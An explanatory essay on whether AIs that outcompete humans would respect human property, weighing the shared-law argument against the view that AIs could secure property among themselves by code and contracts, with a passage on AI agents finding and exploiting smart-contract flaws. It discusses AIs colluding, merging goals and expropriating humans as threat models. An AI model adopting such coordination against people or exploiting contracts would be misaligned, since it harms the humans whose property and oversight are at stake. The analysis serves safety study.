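# Could AIs secure property among themselves by code and contract, without a law that protects humans?

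## Two arguments about AIs and human property

If AI systems come to do most of the world's work and could take what people own by force, their own interests might still give them a reason to leave it alone. Writers on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have disagreed about this since at least 2009. Some make the shared-law argument, which expects AIs to hold property and to want rules that protect it. A general law of property protects every recognised owner against everyone, so AIs that relied on one would have a stake in the rules that also protect people. Expropriation, the taking of property without consent or payment, would then make the taker's own property less secure. Critics reply with the bypass argument, which holds that AIs could secure their property by technical agreements among themselves that need not cover humans.

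Both arguments concern a future with several AI systems, each more capable than people and none able to dominate the rest. The question would not matter if one AI dominated, because, as Katja Grace points out in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an agent more powerful than everyone else combined need not worry about the law. AIs count as separate here only if their goals compete, so copies of one AI do not add to the number. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), treats all instances that work toward the same end as one AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is hard to predict whether several comparable AIs will ever exist side by side.

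### The difficulty that law and code would both solve

Suppose two AIs, A and B, each run a data centre. Each must choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to respect or raid the other's machines. The table lists A's payoff first in each pair. The figures are conventional and also appear in New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

| | B respects | B raids |
|---|---|---|
| **A respects** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
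| **A raids** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B respects A's machines, A gets 3 by respecting B's and 5 by raiding them. If B raids, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by raiding too. The same is true for B, so each agent gets more by raiding whatever the other does, and two agents that reason correctly end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Ordinary exchange has the same structure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised October 2025). Bill and Rose each prefer the other's cap and would both gain by swapping, but each would gain more by receiving the other's cap and keeping their own.

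A law can change the payoffs. If it fines every raider 3 points, raiding yields 2 against a peaceful neighbour and minus 2 against a hostile one, while respect yields 3 and 0, so respect is the better choice either way. Repetition can also help. If the two AIs meet repeatedly with no known last round, each can threaten to raid forever after a single betrayal. Without the fine, this threat is enough to deter raiding if each AI values the next round at least half as much as the present one. Code could instead remove options. If each AI installs a program that respects the other's machines only on proof that the other runs the same program, one can no longer raid while the other respects, which leaves a choice between 3 each and 1 each.

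These remedies affect third parties differently, and much of the later dispute depends on that difference. Whoever levies the fine may well protect other owners too. When the AIs deal with each other repeatedly, each watches how the other behaves and may draw conclusions from how it treats strangers. The paired programs work without a judge or a reputation.

Most real dealings also extend over time, which raises the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side would gain by breaking it later. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, uses this problem to explain why states fight when fighting is costly and some settlement would leave both better off. Suppose two AIs are equally strong, but one is growing faster and will be able to seize the other's holdings next year. It would gladly promise now not to do so, since the promise might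 prevent an attack before it gains the advantage, but nothing will hold it to the promise once it is stronger. The slower AI can foresee this and may strike first. Fearon attributes preventive war to this inability to commit, not to a shift in power alone.

Fearon's other main explanation is private information. Each side knows its own strength and has a motive to misstate it, so the two may fail to find terms both would accept. A device that enforces promises does nothing by itself to solve this problem.

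A credible commitment, one that others believe the party making it will carry out, would help the slower AI. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts incentives to build AI systems that can make such commitments, and calls the ability "dual-use". An AI that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat, which makes extortion and brinkmanship easier.

### The shared-law argument

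In a 2009 essay, *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people living among vastly more capable machines would be like retirees choosing a country to live in. They would have few skills to sell, so they would care mainly whether the locals respected their property. Hanson hoped that people could live on their savings for a very long time in a world they no longer run, provided that the machines "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with people.

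A day later, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson explained why the machines would keep to it. Everyone outside some small group could, in principle, agree to rob that group. Working people could do this to retirees or the idle rich, but they don't. Such a robbery is hard to organise, so it is worthwhile only if the victims own enough. One success would also make the next robbery easier to organise, giving each participant more reason to fear becoming a later victim. Hanson had made the same argument in 1994, using the example of short people who could kill all the tall people tonight but know that blond people might be killed next week. Integration makes the robbery harder still, because a group with friends and trading partners everywhere hears of the plan early and can propose someone else as the victim.

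Hanson later put the point in terms of contract. *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), a comment on the philosopher David Chalmers's work on superintelligence, recommended strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts. Hanson argued that later generations, including machines, should hesitate to break a deeply entrenched practice of contract for fear that the rest of it would unravel, along with the larger social orders built on it. *Chalmers Reply #2* repeats Hanson's practical advice from April 2010 that people and machines use the same, or at least similar, institutions to keep the peace within each group and between the two.

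In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers doubts that people will have enough to offer in payment, and finds it "far from clear" that much more capable systems would have much incentive to respect the existing human legal system. He thinks both matters depend on what the systems value, so Hanson's approach does not avoid the problem of giving AIs the right values. His objection about payment is fair, but his objection about incentives does little to weaken Hanson's mechanism, since fear of being the next victim requires only that an AI wants to keep what it has.

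Grace, who began as a sceptic, describes that mechanism more carefully than Hanson does. In Grace's account, law is a very large group whose members have committed in advance to side with the victim in any smaller conflict. A member who wants to plunder a minority has to win over a majority, weighted by power, all at once. Until then, anyone approached might inform on the conspiracy, which gets easier to spot as it grows. Even if the plunder succeeds, the majority is left in a smaller group with a precedent for plunder. Neither obstacle depends on human kindness, so both might hold among AIs.

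Grace also argues that the mechanism is weakest when an obvious line separates the victims from everyone else. Conspirators can then expect their own side to join them, and the robbery may look like a special case after which everyone can stop. Grace therefore warns against building a clear division into the system from the start, for instance by having humans and AIs use different legal systems, as foreign nations do. Technical agreements that only AIs could join would create such a division.

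### Assadi's version

The fullest recent statement is Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights*, a post last edited in January 2026. Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, wants the law to let AIs earn wages and own things, so that they come to depend on the property system and have something to lose by wrecking it. In a 2026 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (episode 48), Assadi limits the proposal to AIs whose goals are fairly consistent across contexts. The proposal allows for the possibility that people will do no useful work and live entirely on what they own, whereas Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's case for AI rights assumes that AIs will want to hire people.

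Assadi's central example is Alaska, whose total wealth, leaving out federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win the war if it came to one. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the biggest reason the states don't do this is that taking everything Alaskans own would destroy trust in property everywhere, because each owner would wonder who was next. There would also be less to buy, since people stop working and investing when they expect to lose the proceeds.

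The evidence for that last step is Soviet War Communism, the policy of 1918 to 1921 under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned crops. In the interview Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg by almost 60%. A world war and a civil war caused some unknown part of these declines, as the post half acknowledges. The Bolsheviks also took farms and factories from people who were using them to produce things, so their experience is little evidence of what happens when a state robs owners who produce nothing.

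Filan pressed this objection, arguing that property rights are useful because they get economic agents to do useful things, and people in the imagined future do none. Filan also argued that Alaskans could fight back and are in much the same position as other Americans, whereas AIs could distinguish those who contribute from those who don't, and feel safe as contributors. Assadi replies that an AI that is useful today may later become obsolete. The Alaska case can't settle the matter, because affection, the harm a fight would cause and other Americans' fear of being next all help protect Alaskans, and nobody can observe the effect of that fear separately.

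Assadi's argument differs slightly from the prisoner's dilemma because it treats secure property as a focal point in a coordination game. In such a game, each player does best by doing what the others do, and a focal point is the option they settle on because each expects the rest to choose it. A lone AI that robs people while the others uphold the law gets punished. The danger is that AIs move together to another rule, and Assadi concedes that the argument works only if moving would leave them worse off. Assadi considers three rules they might move to.

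One is property for a single superintelligence, since an AI that could overpower everyone would have nobody left to coordinate with. Assadi thinks the likelihood of this depends mostly on whether AI research can speed itself up, which depends on how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if that figure is above one and fizzles out if it is below. Assadi gives about even odds that the figure for AI has recently been above one, but lowers the chance of a software-driven explosion to between 5% and 10%, because the supply of chips would be fixed while it lasted and the AIs would have to generate all their own data. Assadi calls the underlying estimates "extremely noisy".

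Another possibility is a property system only for agents with superhuman skill at coordination. Assadi borrows Fearon's two obstacles, private information and commitment, and argues that AIs will reduce both without abolishing either. Sharing source code won't make promises perfectly credible, because an AI's neural network is opaque even to the AI itself. A jointly built successor, an AI that several AIs design together to carry out their agreement, could contain a back door that one party planted. Assadi concludes that the logic of property will go on constraining AIs as long as they still predict one another's conduct from past conduct.

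The last is property for AIs simply because they are AIs. Assadi replies that most of the world's countless natural divisions never lead to war, let alone extermination. Mixed coalitions of people and AIs seem as likely as a contest between the two. In Assadi's view, denying AIs all rights would make that contest an obvious one and give AIs the grievance of slaves. Grace has the same worry about a clean dividing line, which Assadi would use law to blur.

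*Against Coercion* (November 2026) makes a newer, related argument. It proposes legal personhood for AIs, including ownership of their own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and of the computing resources they need to exist. It argues that AIs would value this as protection against each other as well as against humans, and would help suppress any AI that attempted a takeover. That incentive looks solid when the rogue AI threatens other AIs. They would have much less reason to act against an AI that robbed only humans, unless they took the robbery as a sign that they would be next.

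### The bypass argument

Wei Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, challenges Hanson's condition. AIs may be able to merge into one coherent agent by combining their utility functions, the numerical scores that rank outcomes for each of them. If they can do something like that, there will be "no reason to use laws" to keep the peace among themselves, and even less reason to use the same laws they use with us. Trying to carry today's legal institutions into the AI era to keep humans safe would then probably be futile. Wei Dai claims this only to the extent that AIs are likely to have this ability. The argument would also be weaker if AIs merged into several rival blocs, because each bloc would still need some protection against the others.

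Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on a merger. In the companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine two AIs that agree to leave each other's things alone and to trade for what they want. The AIs could make this bargain without decreeing that most of the Earth's resources belong to people who could not put up much of a fight. Robbing people would not make an AI look like a thief to other AIs, just as taking eggs from his own hen does not make a farmer look like a thief to his neighbours.

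The egg example shows that selective respect for property is possible, since people practise it every day, but it is weaker evidence that AIs would do the same. Hens never owned anything under the farmer's law, whereas AIs that developed within the human economy would have acquired their first property under rules under which people already owned property. Yudkowsky and Soares also make a technical argument that doesn't depend on the analogy. Two AIs might inspect each other's minds to check for honesty. If that proved hard, they might redesign themselves to be easier to inspect, or jointly oversee the building of a third AI that both trusted. People could not take part in these arrangements, because they would lack the skill to tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

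Put together, these claims make an argument with four premises:

1. AIs can make agreements binding on one another by technical means.
2. Those means are enough to secure what each AI holds.
3. They work however the parties treat outsiders, that is, anyone who is not a party to the arrangement.
4. Humans would be outsiders.

It follows that an AI's interest in secure property gives it no reason to spare ours.

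The second premise is much stronger than the first. Two AIs might have a reliable way to settle a payment and still have no protection against a third that enters the data centre and takes the machines. Where technical protection covers only part of what an AI owns, the AI still needs the law for the rest and keeps some of its interest in a working legal system, so the conclusion can be partly true. Assadi's doubts about opaque networks and hidden back doors bear on these two premises.

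The disagreement with Hanson and Grace is sharpest over the third premise. In their mechanism, an AI sees what another AI did to people and revises its estimate of what that AI will do next. If AIs enforce agreements by inspecting code or locking up assets, they may not need that inference. If they rely on each other's records even occasionally, an AI that robs people still risks losing the trust of other AIs. The fourth premise is the one people might hope to make false themselves, since an arrangement that included them would protect them whatever happened to the general law.

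Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion removes only one reason for AIs to show restraint. An AI might still care about people, as Americans care about Alaskans, or want to trade with them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an AI that is misaligned, acquisitive and stronger than humans, in a world with no third party to enforce anything. Where people can move between rival AIs, unrestrained theft drives them away and cuts the thief's future income. Where they are trapped, a patient AI still takes only part of what they make, and if they threaten to produce no more than they need to subsist, it has to pay in advance for the goods it would otherwise steal. These results don't depend on property law, but they do depend on people producing something worth taking, so they would not hold in the future Assadi has in mind, where people live off what they own. Fear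 of resistance might restrain AIs for longer. Assadi observes in the AXRP interview that insurgents often inflict heavy losses on much stronger opponents even when they lose, and that people on their way out could "blow up some stuff that the AIs want".

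## What it takes to keep property secure

A contract right binds only those who signed, while a property right holds against everyone, including strangers and people or AIs that don't exist yet. The bypass argument infers secure property from technical ways of making contracts, so it works only if contracts can also protect property against those who never signed.

### Promises and ownership

*The Property/Contract Interface* (Merrill and Smith 2001) builds on an analysis that the legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld published in 1917. If B owes A a thousand dollars, A has a right only against B. If A owns a field, B must keep off it, and so must a large and indefinite class of other people. Hohfeld thought of ownership as many separate rights, one against each of these people. Merrill and Smith agree with later critics that this account leaves out the role of the thing owned. Strangers owe A a duty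 only because A owns the field, so when A sells it to C, they owe the duty to C instead, even if they never hear of the sale. The owner can also only require strangers to keep off, not to take any action.

Merrill and Smith sort rights by how many people owe the duty and whether the right identifies them.

| | One person or a few owe the duty | Many people owe the duty |
|---|---|---|
| **The right identifies them** | A contract between two people | A standard-form contract with many customers |
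| **The right does not identify them** | A landlord's right against whoever takes over a tenant's lease | Ownership of land |

Like a standard-form contract, a pact among a thousand AIs could bind many parties, but only those it names.

Merrill and Smith argue that people need ownership as well as contracts because it reduces how much they have to learn about each other's rights. Robinson Crusoe and Friday could divide up their island by agreement. But in a society of 1,001 people who settled their rights by contract alone, each person would have to learn what the other 1,000 were entitled to. If learning one person's rights costs X dollars, the total is 1,001,000X. With ownership, each person needs to know only one simple rule, to leave alone anything marked as someone else's, so the cost of each lesson falls to a fraction of X. In return, owners have to accept a short list of standard forms,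 because every new form of ownership would give strangers something more to check.

### Counting the agreements

Signing raises a similar problem. If AIs relied on agreements between pairs, *n* of them would need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements. Ten AIs would need 45 and a thousand would need 499,500, and the next AI to arrive would have to sign with all thousand. (Merrill and Smith's total for a thousand AIs is about twice as large because both members of each pair have to learn the other's rights.) If the agreements list each party's machines, an AI that buys one also needs new promises from everybody else. The parties could instead promise to respect whatever each of them owns at the time, but then they need a way to find out what that is.

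People could not make this many agreements, but AIs might. If an AI could conclude an agreement in a thousandth of a second, it could sign with a million others in about 17 minutes. *Making Coasean Property More Coasean* (Merrill and Smith, 2011) accepts that if transaction costs were zero, the nature of property would not affect how efficiently people allocate resources. Very low transaction costs would therefore weaken the information-cost case for a general law, but they would not stop an AI from refusing to sign because it expects to gain more by raiding, or from demanding a large payment for its signature.

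A single agreement among all the AIs would remove the need for most separate contracts. A thousand AIs would need one text and a thousand signatures, and a newcomer would sign once. If they also kept an open register of who holds what, each sale would take one new entry, and any AI could check who holds a machine before touching it. This arrangement looks much like a general law of property, because it has standard rules, attaches duties to things, and covers parties that know nothing about one another.

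A general law still differs from a members' agreement in whom it covers. The law protects owners who never applied for protection and binds thieves who never agreed to it. A members' agreement protects and binds only its members, so whoever controls admission decides whose property is protected. Merrill and Smith mention fishing communities that have detailed rules for members and keep everyone else off the fishing ground. Those rules would achieve little if any stranger could fish there. AIs with a closed agreement would likewise need some way to keep outsiders off their property, either by their own force or through a law that outsiders obey.

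A property system can protect owners regardless of their skill. Assadi points out that Amazon is far better at organising and contracting than a man selling ice cream on the beach, yet the law protects him from expropriation. AIs could also open their property register to less skilled owners, but they would need a reason to admit those who had little to offer them.

### Law as coordinated punishment

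One possible reason is that they need the newcomers' help to punish thieves. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) model a legal system without a state or police force, in which ordinary parties impose every penalty themselves. A seller deals repeatedly and separately with two buyers, A and B. The buyers pay in advance, and the seller sometimes has a chance to save money by cheating one of them. Neither buyer cares what happens to the other. They can punish the seller only by not buying for a while, and this deters cheating only if both of them do it.

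Suppose, as an invented example, that a seller has two buyers. Each pays 6 for goods that are worth 10 to the buyer and cost the seller 3.5 to supply, and everyone values money next period at 90% of money today. Cheating one buyer saves the seller the 3.5 it would cost to supply the goods. If only that buyer boycotts the seller next period, the seller loses a profit of 2.5, worth 2.25 today, so cheating is still profitable. If both buyers boycott, the seller loses a profit of 5, worth 4.5 today, so honesty is more profitable.

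It is hard to get both buyers to join a boycott. If the seller cheats a buyer in one period out of five, buying is still worth 2 on average, so each buyer gives up 2 by boycotting, and the boycott doesn't recover the victim's loss. The buyers may also disagree about what counts as cheating, and neither can see how the other judges it. Hadfield and Weingast add an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not but has no power to punish anyone. Both buyers boycott the seller after any act it classifies as wrongful. If B ever fails to join, A and the seller conclude that B no longer finds the rules worth supporting, and nobody expects a boycott again.

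B therefore has to compare a loss of 2 now with the value of future protection. If the rules cover everything B regards as cheating, B gains 2 in every later period, which is worth 18 today. As long as B can count on A, joining the boycott is worthwhile even if the rules cover only one in nine of the acts B objects to. If they cover none, B has no reason to boycott anyone, so the rules must protect both buyers.

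Hadfield and Weingast then consider adding a third buyer, C. If A and B can still deter the seller by themselves, the rules can ignore C. In their example, A and B are members of an elite and C is a peasant. If the seller might next have to deal with any two of the three, C's help may be essential, and the rules have to cover C too.

In this model, the law covers those whose help it needs for punishment. Strong AIs that could deter one another without human help could therefore have a stable legal order that left people out, even without any of the technology in the bypass argument. This counts against the shared-law argument, but the model can't test the fear that Hanson and Grace rely on, because A and B are permanent and indispensable and so have no reason to worry that the rules will one day exclude them. Hadfield and Weingast show only that such an order can exist, not how one would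 arise. They suspect that rules are more likely to take hold if they address abstract persons instead of named individuals. Both "owner" and "AI" would be abstract enough, and rules written for "AI" would exclude humans.

### Five tasks for any substitute

Anything that replaces law as the protection of property would have to do five things:

1. Record who owns what.
2. Detect a taking.
3. Deter it or undo it.
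4. Bind newcomers.
5. Survive a change in who is strong.

The record is necessary because strangers can respect ownership only if they can recognise it. A fence may be enough to mark a field, but it can't show who is entitled to an hour of computing time. Some violations are also harder to detect than others. Hadfield and Weingast assume that everyone can see what the seller does, but a thief who copies an AI's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may notice nothing.

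A boycott can deter a thief that depends on trade. It would do little against one that has its own power plants and chip factories, so the other AIs would need force, or a way to recover the property or make it useless to the thief. Every arrangement that rests on consent also has a problem with newcomers, because a newly built AI has not agreed to it. The existing parties could require the builder to make the new AI follow the agreement, but that works only if they know of the builder and can make the builder comply.

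The last task is Fearon's commitment problem applied to property, since a party that has grown strong can ignore the deal it made when it was weaker. Assadi discusses how Andrew Jackson's administration took the land of the Cherokees and other Native American peoples and sent them to Oklahoma, despite their treaties with the US government. Assadi argues that this did the United States considerable harm, because other tribes found it harder to trust American offers and the wars with them got worse. Even if that is right, these consequences did not stop the government from taking the land.

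### What diamond dealers leave to the state

Diamond dealers are a human example of a group that enforces contracts largely by itself. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied the trade in New York, where the Diamond Dealers Club had 2,000 members. A handshake and the words *mazel u'broche*, a Yiddish blessing, make a deal binding. Sellers often hand over stones and wait a month or two for payment. Members agree to bring their diamond disputes with one another to the club's arbitrators, and the club can fine or expel those who go to court without its permission.

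If a member doesn't pay an award within ten working days, the club displays the member's photograph and informs the other exchanges in a world federation of 20. Most dealers often trade abroad, so this can put a member out of business almost immediately. The club can also suspend or expel members. In a typical year, members filed about 150 complaints, of which only 30 to 40 went to judgment. Bernstein concludes that fear for their reputations disciplines dealers more than the arbitrators do. Non-members trade on much the same terms and seldom go to court either.

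Diamond dealers still get some help from the law. New York courts decline to hear disputes that club members have promised to arbitrate, and will turn an unpaid award into a court judgment, although winners rarely ask for this. The club became more cautious about expelling members after one of them, Martin Rapaport, challenged his expulsion in court. By the time of Bernstein's study, it expelled a member only after a court had affirmed the arbitrators' decision.

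The club can settle who owns a stone among its members, but it can't make a bank accept its decision. This limit is clearest when one dealer gives stones to another to sell for them. Under the club's rules, the stones still belong to the first dealer. But if the second goes bankrupt, the courts generally award the stones to the other creditors, or to a bank that has lent money against the second dealer's stock. Dealers can protect themselves by filing a notice with the state, but the paperwork is costly, so they do it only for the largest deals.

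A robber from outside the trade has no reputation in it to lose and no club membership to revoke. Dealers take precautions, such as hiding the fact that they have valuable stones, but against robbers they presumably depend on criminal law much as other New Yorkers do. This is an inference, because Bernstein studied disputes between traders, not robbery. The dealers' private system enforces contracts on top of a general law of property that already covers everyone around them.

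The state is less useful when the thief is a trusted insider. In a review of *Stateless Commerce*, a book on the diamond trade by the legal scholar Barak Richman, Benham notes that a single employee may hold untraceable goods worth $30 million a pound. He quotes Richman's view that courts and police "can do virtually nothing" to secure a promise to pay for diamonds or deliver them later. In an earlier article, Richman credits family and religion with keeping merchants honest. He argues that merchants stay honest even in their last deal so that their children can inherit the business, and that ultra-Orthodox Jews who work in the trade would lose their place in a community they value highly if they stole the stones. AIs would need some other way to deter or prevent betrayal.

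The dealers' reliance on criminal law doesn't show that AIs would need it too, because dealers are a tiny minority among people who could rob them. If every agent able to rob an AI had joined the same agreement, the AIs would not need a law against outsiders. They would need protection from outsiders again whenever somebody built an AI that was able to rob them and had not joined.

The diamond trade has had some success in bringing in newcomers, because dealers want the contacts and supply of stones that membership provides. New trading centres abroad set up exchanges and accepted the federation's rules partly because a steady supply depended on it, at a time when the De Beers cartel controlled 80 to 85% of the world's rough diamonds. A newcomer that could simply take the stones would have had less reason to accept the rules.

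The arrangement has not proved permanent either. Bernstein thought that traders would keep to their private rules only as long as those rules served them better than the courts did. *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (Richman 2017) reports that trust among diamond merchants has since eroded and that they have lost confidence in the industry's arbitration.

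## Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a shared ledger that holds assets and releases them when coded conditions are met. It works like a locked box that holds a diamond buyer's money and opens for the seller once the stones arrive, so the seller can safely deal with a stranger. Smart contracts already hold more than $100 billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026).

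### From vending machines to ledgers

The computer scientist Nick Szabo proposed smart contracts in the mid-1990s, years before anyone built a ledger that could run them. His 1997 essay *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks* traces the idea to the vending machine, which takes coins and hands over a drink without a shopkeeper or a judge. The machine can stand unguarded because breaking into it usually costs more than the coins inside are worth. Szabo wanted to build contract terms into hardware and software so that breaking them would also be expensive. One example was a car bought on credit, whose lock would return control to the lender if the buyer stopped paying.

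Such a program needs a record of ownership that neither party can alter alone. Bitcoin provided one for a single currency in 2009, and Ethereum added general-purpose programs in 2015. Thousands of computers keep copies of the same ledger and run the same programs. To move an asset, its holder signs a request with a private key, a number that only the holder should know, and the computers reject any request that breaks the rules. A program can also hold assets at its own address, which has no private key, so assets leave it only when the program's conditions are met.

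### A deal in computing time and electricity

Suppose AI A runs a data centre and AI B runs a power station. A wants a month of electricity and B wants a month of computing time. They could trade as follows:

1. A and B agree on terms, write them as a program and check the code.
2. Each sends the program a bond, a deposit it will lose if it breaks the deal. If one bond hasn't arrived by a deadline, the program returns the other.
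3. A runs B's computing jobs and B supplies A's electricity, all of it off the ledger.
4. At the end of the month an oracle, a source that reports facts about the outside world to a smart contract, reports whether each side delivered.
5. If both did, the program returns both bonds. If only A failed, the program returns B's bond and pays A's bond to B as well.

The AIs need bonds because the program can't hold electricity or computing time. If they were swapping two ledger assets, the program could make both transfers together or neither, and no one could cheat. If B were paying in coins, the program could hold the coins until A had done the work.

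### How large the bond must be

Suppose A could gain 60 by taking the electricity and using the promised machines for its own jobs, and the oracle would detect this with probability 0.8. Cheating would then cost A, on average, 0.8 times its bond, so the bond must exceed 75 to deter A. In general, if a breach gains *g* and the oracle detects it with probability *p*, the bond must exceed *g*/*p*, so poorer detection requires a larger bond. The bond would have to exceed 120 if the oracle caught only half of all breaches, and 600 if it caught one in ten.

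An oracle can also report that an honest party cheated. If it does so 5% of the time, cheating raises A's chance of losing its bond only from 5% to 80%. The bond must then exceed 60/(0.8 − 0.05) = 80 to deter cheating, and an honest A loses about 4 per deal on average to false reports. If the oracle were equally likely to report cheating whether or not A cheated, no bond would deter A from cheating.

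A smaller bond is enough if A has something else to lose. Suppose A would also lose future trade with B worth 30 if a breach were detected. Any bond above 45 then deters cheating, because A would lose more than 75 in all. AIs that don't want to tie up their money in bonds thus have a reason to keep relying on reputation. In Hanson and Grace's account, reputation would also make an AI that robbed humans look dangerous to other AIs.

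### What a bond can't protect

Bonds work best when the possible gain from cheating is small compared with what the parties own. Suppose A, whose total wealth is 1,000, could seize B's power station, also worth 1,000, with the same 0.8 chance of detection. A's bond would have to exceed 1,250, which is more than A owns. If A locks up a tenth of its wealth, the bond deters only thefts that would gain it less than 80, and A might commit several at once while risking the same bond. Even with perfect detection, two equally rich AIs would have to lock up everything they owned before either bond could deter the theft of everything the other owned, leaving them nothing to use.

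A must also own the bond before pledging it, so some system of ownership has to exist already. For coins, the ledger is that system. A token can represent a power station, but its recipient gets the station only if the occupant leaves or is forced out. In the 1998 essay *Secure Property Titles with Owner Authority*, Szabo proposed that many computers keep copies of a public register of titles. Szabo conceded that thugs could still take physical property by force, but hoped that an accurate register would at least keep undermining their claim to it.

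The chips, land and power stations an AI depends on are physical, and a robber that never signed a contract has no bond to lose by taking them. An AI could make its chips useless to thieves by designing them to stop working without a regular signal from the ledger, much like Szabo's car, but a capable thief might remove the lock.

A thief can reach ledger assets too, by taking the machines or tricking the people that hold the keys. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026), a study of four years of thefts and other attacks, counts 218 incidents with losses of about $7.76 billion. Stolen private keys account for 24.4% of the losses, and phishing and other deception for 19.5%. The ledger can't distinguish a thief with the right key from the owner. An owner can require several keys for each transfer, but this isn't a complete defence. In 2025, thieves used phishing to take $1.44 billion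 from the exchange Bybit, which required several keys.

### Oracles and unforeseen events

All the computers on a ledger have to reach the same result from the same data, so a program can't read a meter itself and depends on whoever sends in the reading. If A has cheated and stands to lose a bond of 80, it will pay up to 80 for a false report that it delivered. B receives the bond if A breaches, so even when A has delivered, B will pay up to 80 for a report of a breach. The program could destroy forfeited bonds, which would remove B's motive to buy a false report but leave B without compensation when A cheats.

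A panel of reporters, each with its own bond, would cost more to bribe than a single one, but somebody would still have to decide which reporters lied. A and B could also drop the oracle and have the program release the bonds only when both sign. Each could then refuse to sign until the other paid extra, the kind of extortion that *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warned about.

How serious this is depends on what the oracle has to report. Both AIs can read an electricity meter at the point where B's line enters A's data centre. B would find it much harder to check that A ran B's jobs correctly and didn't copy the data, though trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs might help.

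Unforeseen events cause a different problem. Suppose a storm brings down B's power line. The oracle correctly reports that no electricity arrived, and the program takes B's bond, although a court might have excused B. A and B could add a clause about storms, but they couldn't add one for every possible accident. Szabo noticed this problem with the car, whose lock should not cut in while the driver is going 75 mph on the freeway. The AIs could instead appoint an arbitrator who could make exceptions, but then they would have to trust that arbitrator.

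### The DAO

In 2016, investors put about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, into The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. Its published terms gave the code priority over any description of it in ordinary language. In June an attacker exploited a flaw in the code and took ether worth about $60 million, according to *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026). Someone claiming to be the attacker then published a letter arguing that the code allowed the withdrawals, so the ether was theirs by right.

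The DAO's rules stopped the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks. In July, most of the people running Ethereum's computers installed new software that moved the ether to a contract from which the investors could reclaim it. A minority rejected the change and kept running the unaltered ledger, now called Ethereum Classic.

A smart contract is final only as long as the people or AIs that run the ledger leave it alone. Here they used their power to return stolen property, but they could as easily have used it to take property from its owner. They also use it selectively. After a fault froze more than 500,000 ether in 2017, the community declined a proposal to release it. Unlike the members of Grace's legal order, Ethereum's users had not committed in advance to side with victims, so victims needed to win a majority each time.

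### AI agents that find flaws

Thieves have continued to find faults in smart contracts. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects 541 thefts from 2020 to 2026, in which attackers made $1.1 billion in total and a median of $49,000. Only 153 of the contracts were designed to let somebody replace the code later, so nobody could repair the other 388 in place. However, anyone who can replace a contract's code to repair it can also change the deal.

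The safeguard missing from an exploited smart contract is often small. For each of 28 real attacks, *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (2026) added one human-written check that the contract should have made. Every check blocked its attack, and 98.3% of 108,637 past transactions still worked as before. An automatic tool found the right check in only 2 of the 28 cases. The people who wrote the checks knew how each attack had worked, a large advantage that the parties to a new contract don't have.

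AI agents have become good at finding such faults. In December 2025 Anthropic published a study in which Xiao, Killian and colleagues gave ten models 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025, in simulated copies of the ledgers. The models found working attacks on 207 of them. The models might have read about the older thefts in training, so the researchers also looked separately at contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. On these, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded in 56% of cases and took $4.6 million in simulation. A year earlier, AI agents had succeeded in 2% of cases.

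Xiao and colleagues then ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known faults. The models found two new faults, worth $3,694 in total to an attacker, and running GPT-5 on the whole set cost $3,476. The researchers could not reach the developers of either contract. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money from one and returned it to its owners. A real attacker robbed the other contract four days after the AI had found the fault.

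Later results are stronger. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at carrying out attacks on a set of 117 faults from 40 professional audits and audit competitions. GPT-5, a model about six months older, scored 33.3%. In May, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) repeated Anthropic's test with 12 contracts that thieves had attacked since the start of the year. Claude Mythos Preview broke all 12 and took $35 million in simulation. The amount that Anthropic's models could take had been doubling about every three weeks since Opus 4.5. But 12 contracts are a small sample, and in tests like these a few contracts that hold large sums account for most of the money.

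Repairing smart contracts seems to be harder for AI agents than attacking them. The best agent in Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, scored 43.7% at attacking contracts, 37.5% at detecting faults and 23.4% at patching them. The tasks aren't directly comparable, because the agents already knew which function was faulty when they attacked. About 48% of GPT-5.5's patches stopped the attack, but half of those also blocked legitimate transactions.

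Both AIs in a contract would have these skills, and they could use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification. A proof would rule out many faults, but it could not show that the specification captured everything A and B meant to agree on. Long contracts would be especially risky. If a contract locks up assets for ten years, its code is usually open to inspection the whole time, so it has to withstand attacks by AIs much more capable than those that wrote it.

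### Smart contracts and the five tasks

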